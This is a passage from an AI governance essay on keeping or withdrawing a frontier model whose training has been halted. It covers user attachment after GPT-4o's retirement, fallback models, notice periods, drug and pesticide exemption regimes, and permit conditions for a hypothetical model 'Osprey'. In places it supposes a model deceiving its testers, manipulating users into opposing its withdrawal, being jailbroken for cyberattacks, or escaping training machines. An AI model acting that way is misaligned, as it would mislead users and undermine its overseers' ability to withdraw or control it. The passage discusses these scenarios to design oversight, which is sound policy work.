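OpenAI's GPT-4o is a better test of long dependence. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative projects, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

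*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during nine days of that protest. About 13% of the posts described dependence at work, such as a creative business that had used GPT-4o as a partner. About 27% described attachment, and 6.3% described both. One user had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Few people discussed moving to another service.

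All these people had chosen to post about the withdrawal, so the percentages can't be applied to GPT-4o's users as a whole. The 13% also doesn't measure lost skill, because someone can find a tool very useful and still work well without it. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test people without AI before they adopted a model and again after months of regular use, and compare them with people who had never used it.

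OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share among paying subscribers was presumably higher, if OpenAI's total included free users who could not select GPT-4o.

The second withdrawal provoked more posts than the first, despite the notice and the low usage. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August to March, and daily activity peaked around the final retirement. Only 6,270 accounts wrote them, averaging nearly ten posts each. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. Most users had probably switched to other models by then, leaving a small group unusually attached to GPT-4o. A developer that waits for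 usage to fall before withdrawing a halted model might therefore still face fierce protest.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway. User pressure had reversed the first withdrawal within days, but it delayed the model's retirement by only about six months. OpenAI used that time to make newer models friendlier and easier to customise. The delay was a reasonable way to retire an ageing product, but it would have been much harder to justify if GPT-4o could have helped someone attack a power grid.

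Developers who had built software on GPT-4o could still use the model through OpenAI's API. But four days after the retirement, according to Wu, OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

Attachment can also be part of the safety problem. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how different GPT models treat vulnerable users, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose withdrawing it. If Larkfield had halted Osprey for manipulating users, those users' pleas to keep it would be poor evidence that it was safe.

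### Ways to limit dependence

Larkfield could name Heron as Osprey's fallback and require customers to run their work on Heron one day a month. Customers would find out which of their programs fail on Heron while they could still use Osprey to help fix them. A customer worried about staff losing skills could have them do some of that day's work without AI.

The fallback must not share the fault that caused the halt. If Osprey deceived its testers and Larkfield had trained Heron in much the same way, Larkfield might have to withdraw both. Customers who couldn't accept that risk would need a model from another developer. After the Fable 5 suspension, Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, told businesses to "plan a second model into the contract" (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Tandon recommends treating models as interchangeable parts. He points out that nobody can revoke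 an open-weight model that a company runs on its own machines, though closed models are still more capable.

Security teams may have no equivalent fallback, because they use Osprey for an ability that other models don't have. They could search for new flaws only as fast as they can repair the old ones without Osprey, so that they would not be left with a long list of unrepaired flaws if Larkfield withdrew the model.

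If Larkfield offered the model on fixed-term contracts of 90 days, it would need a reason to continue the service instead of a reason to stop it. Renewal could become routine, however, and each one would add another 90 days of dependence. To reduce that risk, Larkfield could renew only for customers who had recently passed a fallback test. The Pentagon's slow move away from Claude suggests that the contracts would also need to give large organisations time to leave.

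Larkfield could prohibit customers from using Osprey to run a hospital, a power grid or a payment system, so that nobody's treatment or electricity depended on a model it might have to withdraw. The rule should still let these organisations use Osprey to look for flaws in their software, because they have some of the best reasons to do so. A hospital, for example, could inspect its systems with Osprey but not use it to set drug doses. If Larkfield withdrew the model, the inspection would stop but patients would still get their medicine. The rule would also have to cover suppliers, since a hospital might otherwise buy scheduling software without knowing that it relied on Osprey.

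None of these measures does much about attachment. The simplest precaution is not to offer a halted model as a companion, since other models can provide conversation without the dangerous ability. For people who are already attached, Lai suggests archives and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to another model.

### Notice periods and emergency withdrawals

Advance notice gives customers time to move their software and find staff. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that, as well as notice, some organisations get a transition period in which they can turn selected older models back on while they adapt. These arrangements suit a planned retirement, where a few more weeks of service do little harm.

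In an emergency, the developer may need above all to avoid those weeks of delay. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak on a Monday that lets anyone use Osprey for serious cyberattacks. If Larkfield has promised 14 days' notice, attackers can use the jailbreak for those 14 days, and the announcement gives them a reason to hurry. Larkfield could instead disconnect Osprey that evening, but then even the customers who most need notice would get none.

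Larkfield could reduce the conflict by withdrawing only part of the service. It could suspend public access and keep a few vetted users connected, or block all cybersecurity requests and leave the rest running. Either step might be enough against a jailbreak that outsiders exploit, but not if Osprey itself had started to deceive its users.

Contracts should therefore promise notice for a planned retirement and state plainly that an emergency withdrawal may come without notice. Customers then have to prepare before they start using the model. Larkfield could require customers to show that their work would run on the fallback before connecting them. Some customers would find this too much trouble and stay with Heron, which would leave fewer people to disconnect in an emergency.

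## Restricted use after a ban on a drug and a pesticide

No developer has served a halted model under restrictions for years, so evidence about how such permissions develop has to come from other fields. Two cases have long records. The makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it in 2005 and brought it back 16 months later under a restricted programme. Also in 2005, rich countries banned most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide but let some farmers continue under exemptions that took two decades to end.

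### The withdrawal and return of natalizumab

In multiple sclerosis, immune cells attack the brain and spinal cord. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, keeps many of these cells out of the brain. In trials it reduced relapses by 67%, according to *Updates and advances in multiple sclerosis neurotherapeutics*. But having fewer immune cells can leave the brain less protected against the JC virus, which lies dormant in many people. If the virus reactivates, it can cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables the patient.

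The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in November 2004. Three trial patients then developed PML, and two of them died. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* notes that one of the three was taking the drug for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug in February 2005, and the FDA put trials of it on hold.

Doctors re-examined the trial participants and found no more cases. The FDA let a trial resume in February 2006. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that the agency's advisory committee voted unanimously a month later for the drug's return. Sales could resume from 5 June. The agency acknowledged that some patients would still die, according to FDAnews (2006).

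Patients had strong reasons to want the drug back, since it was about twice as effective as the alternatives at preventing relapses. UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, described one patient, Jane Fallon, who could hardly walk, had few treatments left and welcomed the decision. But FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* cited the re-examination and the committee's advice as reasons for the decision, not campaigning by patients. Patients contributed most clearly as trial participants, because their examinations supplied the evidence.

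### How the restricted programme works

The programme, called TOUCH, controls each step between the manufacturer and the patient:

- Only registered doctors may prescribe the drug, only registered pharmacies may supply it, and only registered centres may infuse it.
- Each patient must discuss the risks with a doctor, agree to the rules and enrol.
- Before treatment starts, the doctor obtains a brain scan, which later helps to distinguish PML from worsening multiple sclerosis.
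- Before an infusion, staff complete a checklist and confirm that the prescriber has cleared the patient, according to *Melanoma complicating treatment with natalizumab for multiple sclerosis*.
- Doctors evaluate the patient three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that. Biogen Idec receives regular reports on each patient's condition.

The FDA also restricted the drug to patients who had not responded well enough to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Patients could not take it with other drugs that alter the immune system.

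Biogen Idec and the drug's distributor, Elan, ran the programme, so the companies that profited from the drug also collected the evidence about its safety. However, the FDA reviewed their periodic reports.

### What later data showed

In 2006 the FDA did not yet know that long treatment makes PML more likely. A systematic review, *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*, gives an incidence roughly 40 times as high in the fourth year of treatment as in the first.

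Data from TOUCH helped researchers identify three main risk factors, according to *Controversies in neuroimmunology*: more than two years of treatment, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies showing exposure to the JC virus. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* puts the risk below 0.1 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies and at up to 23 per 1,000 for those with all three factors. The 2006 estimate of one case per 1,000 patients did not separate these groups.

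Doctors can now choose patients more carefully and retest those without antibodies, about a tenth of whom develop them each year. They can also leave more time between infusions, which seems to lower the risk without making the drug less effective, according to TOUCH data cited in *MS treatment de-escalation*. Doctors learned things from restricted use that the original trials were too short to show, though some patients became infected in the process. These figures compare groups of people taking the drug, so they can't show how many infections the registration rules prevented.

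The programme was also slow to apply its own findings. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises it for not requiring doctors to report patients' antibody status, even though some doctors were not testing for it.

Natalizumab has since become one of the most widely used of the highly effective drugs for multiple sclerosis. Stopping it can make the disease flare up, so most patients who stop need another treatment, according to *Multiple sclerosis*, a 2025 review. A second withdrawal would therefore itself cause harm. The FDA wanted suitable patients to have the drug and never aimed to reduce its use to zero, so this growth in use does not mean the programme failed. But the programme replaced the original withdrawal rather than making a small exception to it.

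### The test for a methyl bromide exemption

Farmers put methyl bromide gas into soil before planting to control pests, weeds and diseases. The gas is toxic to people and damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to end production and consumption by the start of 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with exemptions for "critical" uses.

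TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, sets out the test. A government that wants an exemption has to show that:

- going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market;
- users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment;
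- they have taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions;
- existing stocks cannot meet the need;
- someone is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

The panel's methyl bromide committee, whose members come from many countries and declare their interests, reviews each request. It uses standard assumptions about how much gas a treatment needs, and reduces the amount if growers could use less, for example by covering the soil with a less permeable plastic film. It then makes a recommendation, and the treaty's members decide at their annual meeting.

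Governments then allocate the permitted amount. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's *List of Critical Uses* specifies a group of growers, a place and a condition for each use. For example, Michigan growers of cucurbits, the family that includes cucumbers, qualified if they faced moderate to severe soil disease. The agency revised the list every year, and ginger, tobacco, golf courses and pistachios eventually dropped off it.

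The sociologist Brian Gareau argues that this test was weaker than the one for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), an earlier group of banned chemicals. The CFC test covered the functioning and welfare of society, whereas the methyl bromide test gave more weight to how particular users would fare in the market. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* cites a related criticism that the committee analysed market disruption without weighing it against the harm to health and the environment.

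### Lobbying by strawberry growers

Growers of California strawberries, one of the state's most lucrative crops, fought hard for exemptions for methyl bromide. Rodger Wasson of the California Strawberry Commission was a witness at the House Agriculture Committee's 2005 hearing, *Review the Methyl Bromide Critical Use Exemption*. The commission represented about 600 growers, shippers and processors. The Produce News' *California Strawberry Commission goes to bat for methyl bromide* credited lobbying by the commission and others with staving off a complete phase-out, and reported that the commission had spent more than $8 million on research into alternatives. A campaigner quoted in E Magazine's *Strawberry Fields* objected that the industry had known for 13 years that it had to stop using methyl bromide.

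The lobbying continued for years. In October 2012, California's agriculture and environment agencies (CDFA and CalEPA, 2012) wrote to the federal government asking it to support further exemptions for strawberries. They said growers had cut their use of methyl bromide by nearly 80% since 1991, while increasing the area planted by more than 80% and the value of the crop by 280%. The agencies presented this as evidence of good faith, but it also suggests that the industry could prosper with much less of the gas. *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) compared earlier predictions with what happened as the exemptions shrank, and its results contradicted the industry's claims.

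Julie Guthman, a researcher at UC Santa Cruz, argues that the exemptions made the industry slower to develop substitutes, which would have made the exemptions unnecessary. If she is right, permitted use weakened the ban for a time by making that work less urgent.

### From 16,050 tonnes to none

The treaty's members nevertheless approved less and less. The table gives the exemptions for rich countries.

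| Year | Approved, all rich countries (tonnes) | Of which United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 |
| 2017 | 35 | 0 |
| 2020 | 34 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The amount for developing countries also fell after their own deadline, from 333 tonnes in 2015 to 19 in 2023, the last year they had an exemption.

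Outside review accounts for part of the decline. In every year from 2005 to 2013 except 2010, the members approved 14% to 20% less than governments requested. The committee used the last approved amount as the baseline for the next request, so a cut one year made it harder to ask for more the next. Governments also asked for less as growers found alternatives.

The early figures overstate how fast farmers gave up the gas, because farmers could also use old stocks. American companies reported stocks of 12,994 tonnes for 2004, more than the country's whole exemption for 2005. TEAP notes that the owners of such stocks may be unable or unwilling to supply critical users. It also warns that a smaller exemption does not prove that growers have switched to an alternative.

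The last exemption was for one strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. It stayed at 5.261 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2020, despite annual review. The island depends on groundwater for drinking, and its government had banned the main chemical alternatives for fear of contamination. One of them, chloropicrin, was already in the methyl bromide mixture that the nursery was allowed to use. Canada eventually accepted that the nursery could grow its plants indoors without soil. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* approved 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and recorded Canada's commitment not to ask again. By May 2026 no country had submitted a new request, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026).

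### The exemption that did not shrink

The treaty has a separate exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which kill pests in traded goods such as logs and fruit. The exemption has no cap or expiry date, and countries don't have to apply for it. They reported using about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide this way in 2024, half the amount approved for all critical uses in 2005. Its concentration in the atmosphere has barely fallen since 2019. Continuing quarantine use is one reason, though unreported uses may also contribute.

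A lack of substitutes explains only some of this. TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025) estimated that pre-shipment treatments make up about 35% of the total and that alternatives exist for most of them. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 after tightening its own rules, though some of the fumigation moved to India.

An uncapped exemption also gives users a reason to reclassify their work. The United States is the only country that counts treating plant nursery soil as a quarantine use, and it may have used up to 1,476 tonnes for this in 2009. An American nursery could therefore do much the same work as the Canadian nursery without asking the treaty's members, though the Canadian nursery had to justify its five tonnes every year.

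### What made exemptions shrink, persist or grow

| | Natalizumab | Methyl bromide, critical uses | Methyl bromide, quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named user | Every patient, doctor and centre | Crop, group of growers and place | Any user whose treatment qualifies |
| Measured quantity | No overall limit | Annual limit in tonnes | Countries report it, without a limit |
| Expiry date | None, but a check on each patient every six months | Usually one year | None |
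| Outside reviewer | FDA, using the companies' reports | International committee, then a vote | No advance review under the treaty |
| Available substitute | Less effective drugs | More over time, with local gaps | For most pre-shipment uses, fewer for quarantine |
| Result | Use grew | Fell to zero | About 8,000 tonnes a year |

Naming the users did not limit the total, since TOUCH recorded every patient but nothing stopped doctors from enrolling more. The expiry date probably mattered most for methyl bromide, because growers and their governments had to make their case again each year. The expiry date worked together with the annual limit, which gave reviewers a number to reduce. Substitutes were also necessary, as the Canadian nursery shows, but they weren't enough to end quarantine use. There are only three exemptions, and they differ in many ways, so nobody can work out exactly how much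 each feature contributed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators can count vials of a drug and tonnes of a pesticide, and both are used up. But someone who stole a halted model's weights could copy them without limit. A dose of natalizumab also has the same effect every year, whereas new software can make a model more capable after its training has stopped.

An AI developer can use a halted model to help build its successor, whereas a pesticide's maker does not use the pesticide to design the next one. A company could therefore cut the number of customers every year, as the treaty's members cut the pesticide's tonnage, and still increase the danger through its own use of the model.

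The harms differ as well. Natalizumab's main risk falls on patients who have agreed to take it. Each tonne of methyl bromide adds a little to the damage to the ozone layer, so halving the tonnage roughly halves the harm. If an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, a single permitted user could cause most of the harm the halt was meant to prevent.

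## Rules a halt could set for continued use

Each critical-use exemption for methyl bromide specified a user, an amount and an end date. A training halt could set similar terms for continued use of the model that triggered it. The proposals published in 2025 and 2026 contain detailed limits on new training, but much less about models that already exist when a halt begins.

### What draft agreements permit

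The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to postpone superintelligence until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need inspectors' approval. Developers could use up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations to further train a model that existed before the treaty.

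This separate limit reflects what governments could enforce. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues considered it "not feasible to prevent people from using them", though governments could prevent large modifications. Their commentary on data centres lists "running old models" as a permitted activity.

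MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article I of the draft prohibits developing or deploying superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model whose training was halted because of its skill at cyberattack would fall well short of that definition, so the ban on deployment would not apply to it.

The limit on further training would still let a developer repair a halted model, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. A developer could also use the permitted training for reinforcement learning that makes the model more capable. The limit is about 2% of the computation used to train gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It applies to each run, and Article IV has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model.

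Article IV also contains a kind of halt trigger. If an approved run shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the treaty's technical body can order a pause. The article does not specify whether the developer may use or sell the version it has already trained during the pause.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling training is enough only if the halt begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe through inference, or automate much of AI development, governments "must apply controls to both inference and training". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists restrictions on inference separately from those on training, as a way to prevent misuse or uncontrolled automated research.

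The "hardwired pause" described in Mint would end production of chips that can train frontier models, phase out existing ones, and leave only chips for running "approved models". The researchers behind it believe it could last a decade or more. Someone would have to decide whether to approve a halted model, and a mistake would be hard to correct because nobody can retrain a model whose weights are built into a chip.

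### What the 2026 calls for a slower pace cover

Most of the prominent calls for restraint in 2026 concern how fast AI improves. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A company could do that while still selling all its existing models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, his proposal would give companies time to test and safeguard their most capable models before deploying them or using them to train successors.

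Amodei's proposals for legislation in November went further and would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains. A model already on sale would have passed all three assessments by the time its successor triggered a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Holding a model back could mean stopping its training, its internal use or its sale.

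OpenAI's calls also focus on development. Its *AI policy window* advocates international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", and its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit could permit continued use of a halted model just below it.

Some calls to slow AI development could indirectly restrict the use of existing models. In a letter quoted in Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, thousands of AI company employees asked Washington to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. A pause on research would stop developers from using a halted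 model to design its successor, even if customers could still use it for tasks such as writing letters.

### Eight conditions for continued service

The table sets out conditions that a halt could impose on the developer of a halted model.

| Condition | What it prevents | What it costs | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service only at the capability tested | Upgrades during the halt | Customers miss improvements | Customers build better software around the model |
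| Retesting when tools change | Reliance on outdated results | Testers' time and slower releases of new features | The developer splits one large change into many small ones |
| No customer data for training | Sales that produce training material for the successor | Data that could improve safety | The developer stores the data until the halt ends |
| No use in AI research | Faster work on the successor | Slower safety research | Staff describe research as ordinary programming |
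| Cap on inference computing | Very long or large tasks | Queues and higher prices | Users divide a task among accounts |
| Named users | Anonymous misuse | Some legitimate users can't get in | Users share or sell their logins |
| Expiry date | Permission that continues by default | Customers can't plan far ahead | Renewal becomes routine |
| Revenue held aside or spent on safety | Sales that pay for the next training run | Less money to survive the halt | The developer relabels spending it had already planned |

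A former US official who negotiated security agreements with companies argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the terms of such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and should use "will" or "shall". A promise that Larkfield, the invented developer, "should avoid" using its halted model Osprey in AI research would be almost impossible to enforce. If Larkfield instead promised that it "will" block Osprey on its research machines and hand over the access logs every week, an inspector could check whether it had complied.

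**Capability and tools.** A permit for Osprey would have to list its weights, tools, memory and maximum reasoning time, because all of these affect what it can do. An inspector could check the weights with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector could also rerun a sample of recorded requests and compare the answers to confirm that customers are getting the same version. MIRI's draft includes rerunning as a way to check what data centres are doing.

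Larkfield should be free to add a filter immediately, but if it retrains Osprey to refuse more requests, it should have to test the new version before serving it. The permit should also require monthly tests, because requiring tests only after "major" changes would encourage Larkfield to make many minor ones instead. The monthly tests could include the best software that customers or other companies have built around the model.

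**Customer data.** The ban on training with customer data should cover all data collected during the halt, and it should stay in force after training resumes. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see a developer's training data before any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and could look for conversations with Osprey. Smaller runs would not be checked, and a developer could complete one in about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

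**AI research.** *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on how to enforce a pause, notes that existing models already considerably speed up the development of their successors. The evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a six-month halt Larkfield would need about 58% of the computation it had originally planned for Osprey's successor. If Osprey doubled the pace of research, Larkfield would need only 33%. This rough calculation probably overstates the reduction, because researchers who can't do large training runs would learn more slowly.

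The ban should last as long as the halt, because a long halt would outlast both Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. Larkfield could exempt a named safety team working on separate machines from the ban. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can audit Anthropic's schedule. Evaluators with the same access as employees could at least see which teams were using the model.

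**Inference computing.** *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) includes a model's uses at inference time, and the amount of computing available for them, among the things that verification could cover. A cap on Osprey's total computing would restrict automated research, which may need thousands of copies running at once. It would do little against a cyberattack, which needs only a tiny share of the total, so a limit on each task would help more against one. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours, with up to 64 helper agents, to produce its first working attack on a browser. A limit of four hours and four helpers would have interrupted that attempt, though a patient attacker could save the results and continue the next day.

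**Named users and expiry dates.** The US government imposed something like a named-users condition in June 2026, when OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. An expiry date adds uncertainty for the organisations that get access, but it also requires Larkfield to show regularly that the service is still worth the risk.

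**Revenue.** In the earlier example, Osprey brought in $50 million of Larkfield's $150 million weekly revenue. A rule that made Larkfield set aside all of Osprey's revenue for 26 weeks would leave it with $1.3 billion less to spend than without a halt. Withdrawing Osprey would cost it only $780 million if customers moved 40% of their Osprey spending to its older model, Heron. The rule would therefore give Larkfield a reason to withdraw Osprey even from defenders who needed it.

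A better rule would set aside only the profit from Osprey, with an auditor checking that Larkfield hadn't inflated the costs. A trustee should return the money on a fixed date, because returning it when training resumed would give Larkfield another reason to end the halt. If Larkfield had to spend the money on safety instead, the spending should come on top of its previous safety budget. Otherwise it could pay existing safety staff from Osprey's profits and use the savings to buy chips.

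### Who should decide on renewal

The developer knows its model best and can react fastest, but it profits if use is renewed. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes. Under the White House Accord, companies commit to working with an external auditor, and an independent board committee is supposed to oversee the results. But the accord doesn't establish a common auditor appointed by the government (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

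Developers could also decide jointly whether the model stays in use. OpenAI's November proposal for capability limits also relies on joint decisions, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Companies would find it awkward to vote on whether a competitor may keep selling its best product. Holland & Knight warns that agreements between competitors to slow development could already break American antitrust law.

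A regulator can legally enforce its decision, but a government may want the model for its own army and may favour some companies over others. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would initially make up an executive council that takes its main decisions by consensus, so each could block the other.

The best arrangement is probably for an outside panel to examine the evidence and publish a recommendation, and for a regulator to decide. Larkfield would supply the evidence and could stop service at any time without permission. If the regulator couldn't decide, Osprey's permit would expire and the halt would continue.

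Emergencies need a faster procedure. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A regulator could have a similar power to suspend Osprey for 30 days while the panel examines the evidence.

### Why service and training need separate tests

The regulator should end service if the safeguards no longer keep the risk down. The evidence might be a serious jailbreak that Larkfield can't quickly block, a retest showing that new tools have made Osprey much more dangerous, or missing records of what users did. The regulator should also end service if the benefit disappears, for example because a less dangerous model can now find the same software flaws.

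Ending the halt requires evidence about the next model. Before the halt ends, outsiders should test the security of the training machines. Larkfield should explain what caused the original result, forecast what further training will do, and set points at which it will stop and test again. OpenAI argues that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

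For MIRI's much longer halt, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a "years-long track record" of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details open. Forum readers discussing the draft in *New report* disagreed about whether the draft has an exit plan, and one replied that it creates a body able to change the rules. That body could end the halt, but this leaves open what evidence it should require.

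A good service record can't replace this evidence. Suppose customers give Osprey 3 million tasks and nobody detects a severe incident. If *p* is the chance of an incident in each task and *n* is the number of tasks, the highest rate consistent with this record at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3 million tasks, the limit is about one incident per million. This assumes that monitors catch every incident and that future tasks resemble past ones. Even then, the limit applies only to Osprey with its current safeguards and users. Osprey's successor has done none of those tasks, so the record gives no limit for it. The record also doesn't show whether an agent could escape from Larkfield's training machines.

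The tests can also give the opposite results. If someone publishes a jailbreak for Osprey, Larkfield may have to suspend the service even though its training machines remain secure.

Anthropic's delay to pre-training shows how vague a test for restarting can be. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The number of issues fixed reflects effort but doesn't show how many remain.

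### A hospital network, a bank and an army

Suppose Osprey has crossed a cyber threshold and Larkfield has halted its training. Osprey follows instructions and behaved honestly in tests, so the main danger is misuse. Three customers apply to use it, and the regulator approves these terms:

| | Hospital network | Bank | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants | To find flaws in its own systems | To attack its own payment network as a test, and to build a fraud detector | A copy on a classified network |
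| What it gets | Lists of flaws and suggested repairs | Direct use of Osprey for supervised tests; Heron for the fraud detector | Lists of flaws, from a sealed copy that an inspector can switch off |
| Named users | 20 | 10 | 20, all with security clearance |
| Limit per task | 12 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Permit lasts | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |

All three must also accept the monthly tests and the bans on using Osprey's data for training or Osprey itself for AI research.

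The hospital network has the simplest case because it can learn what to repair without its staff steering the model. Because Osprey might encounter patients' records, the network keeps the logs on its own machines, where the panel can inspect them. To renew its permit, it must show that it is repairing the flaws Osprey finds.

The bank needs more dangerous access, so its permit allows fewer users and shorter tasks, and expires sooner. Building its fraud detector is a form of AI development, but MIRI's draft would encourage exemptions for safe AI with a narrow purpose, and the detector would probably qualify. The bank may train it on its own transactions but not on Osprey's answers, which could pass on some of Osprey's abilities.

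The army can't send classified code to Larkfield, so it can't use the model as a service on Larkfield's machines. MIRI's draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The regulator adopts a similar arrangement, with a cleared inspector, and requires the army to report flaws in commercial software to the makers. If the army refuses, it doesn't get a copy of the model. A national security exemption could remove the regulator's power to impose these terms, and Larkfield would then have to negotiate them by contract.

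In the fourth month, another company releases software that greatly improves Osprey's attacks, and in the next test the safeguards no longer stop them reliably. The regulator suspends the bank's permit because bank staff could use the new software with Osprey. The hospital network and the army can't connect Osprey to the new software, so they keep their lists of flaws.

After six months, no severe incident has come to light, and Larkfield asks the regulator to renew the hospital network's permit and end the halt. The panel recommends renewing the permit because the network has repaired most of the flaws and no other model finds as many. Larkfield's only evidence for ending the halt is the same clean record, so the panel asks for an outside test of the training machines and a plan for stopping the next run if it goes wrong. The regulator renews the permit and keeps the halt in place until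 Larkfield can provide both.
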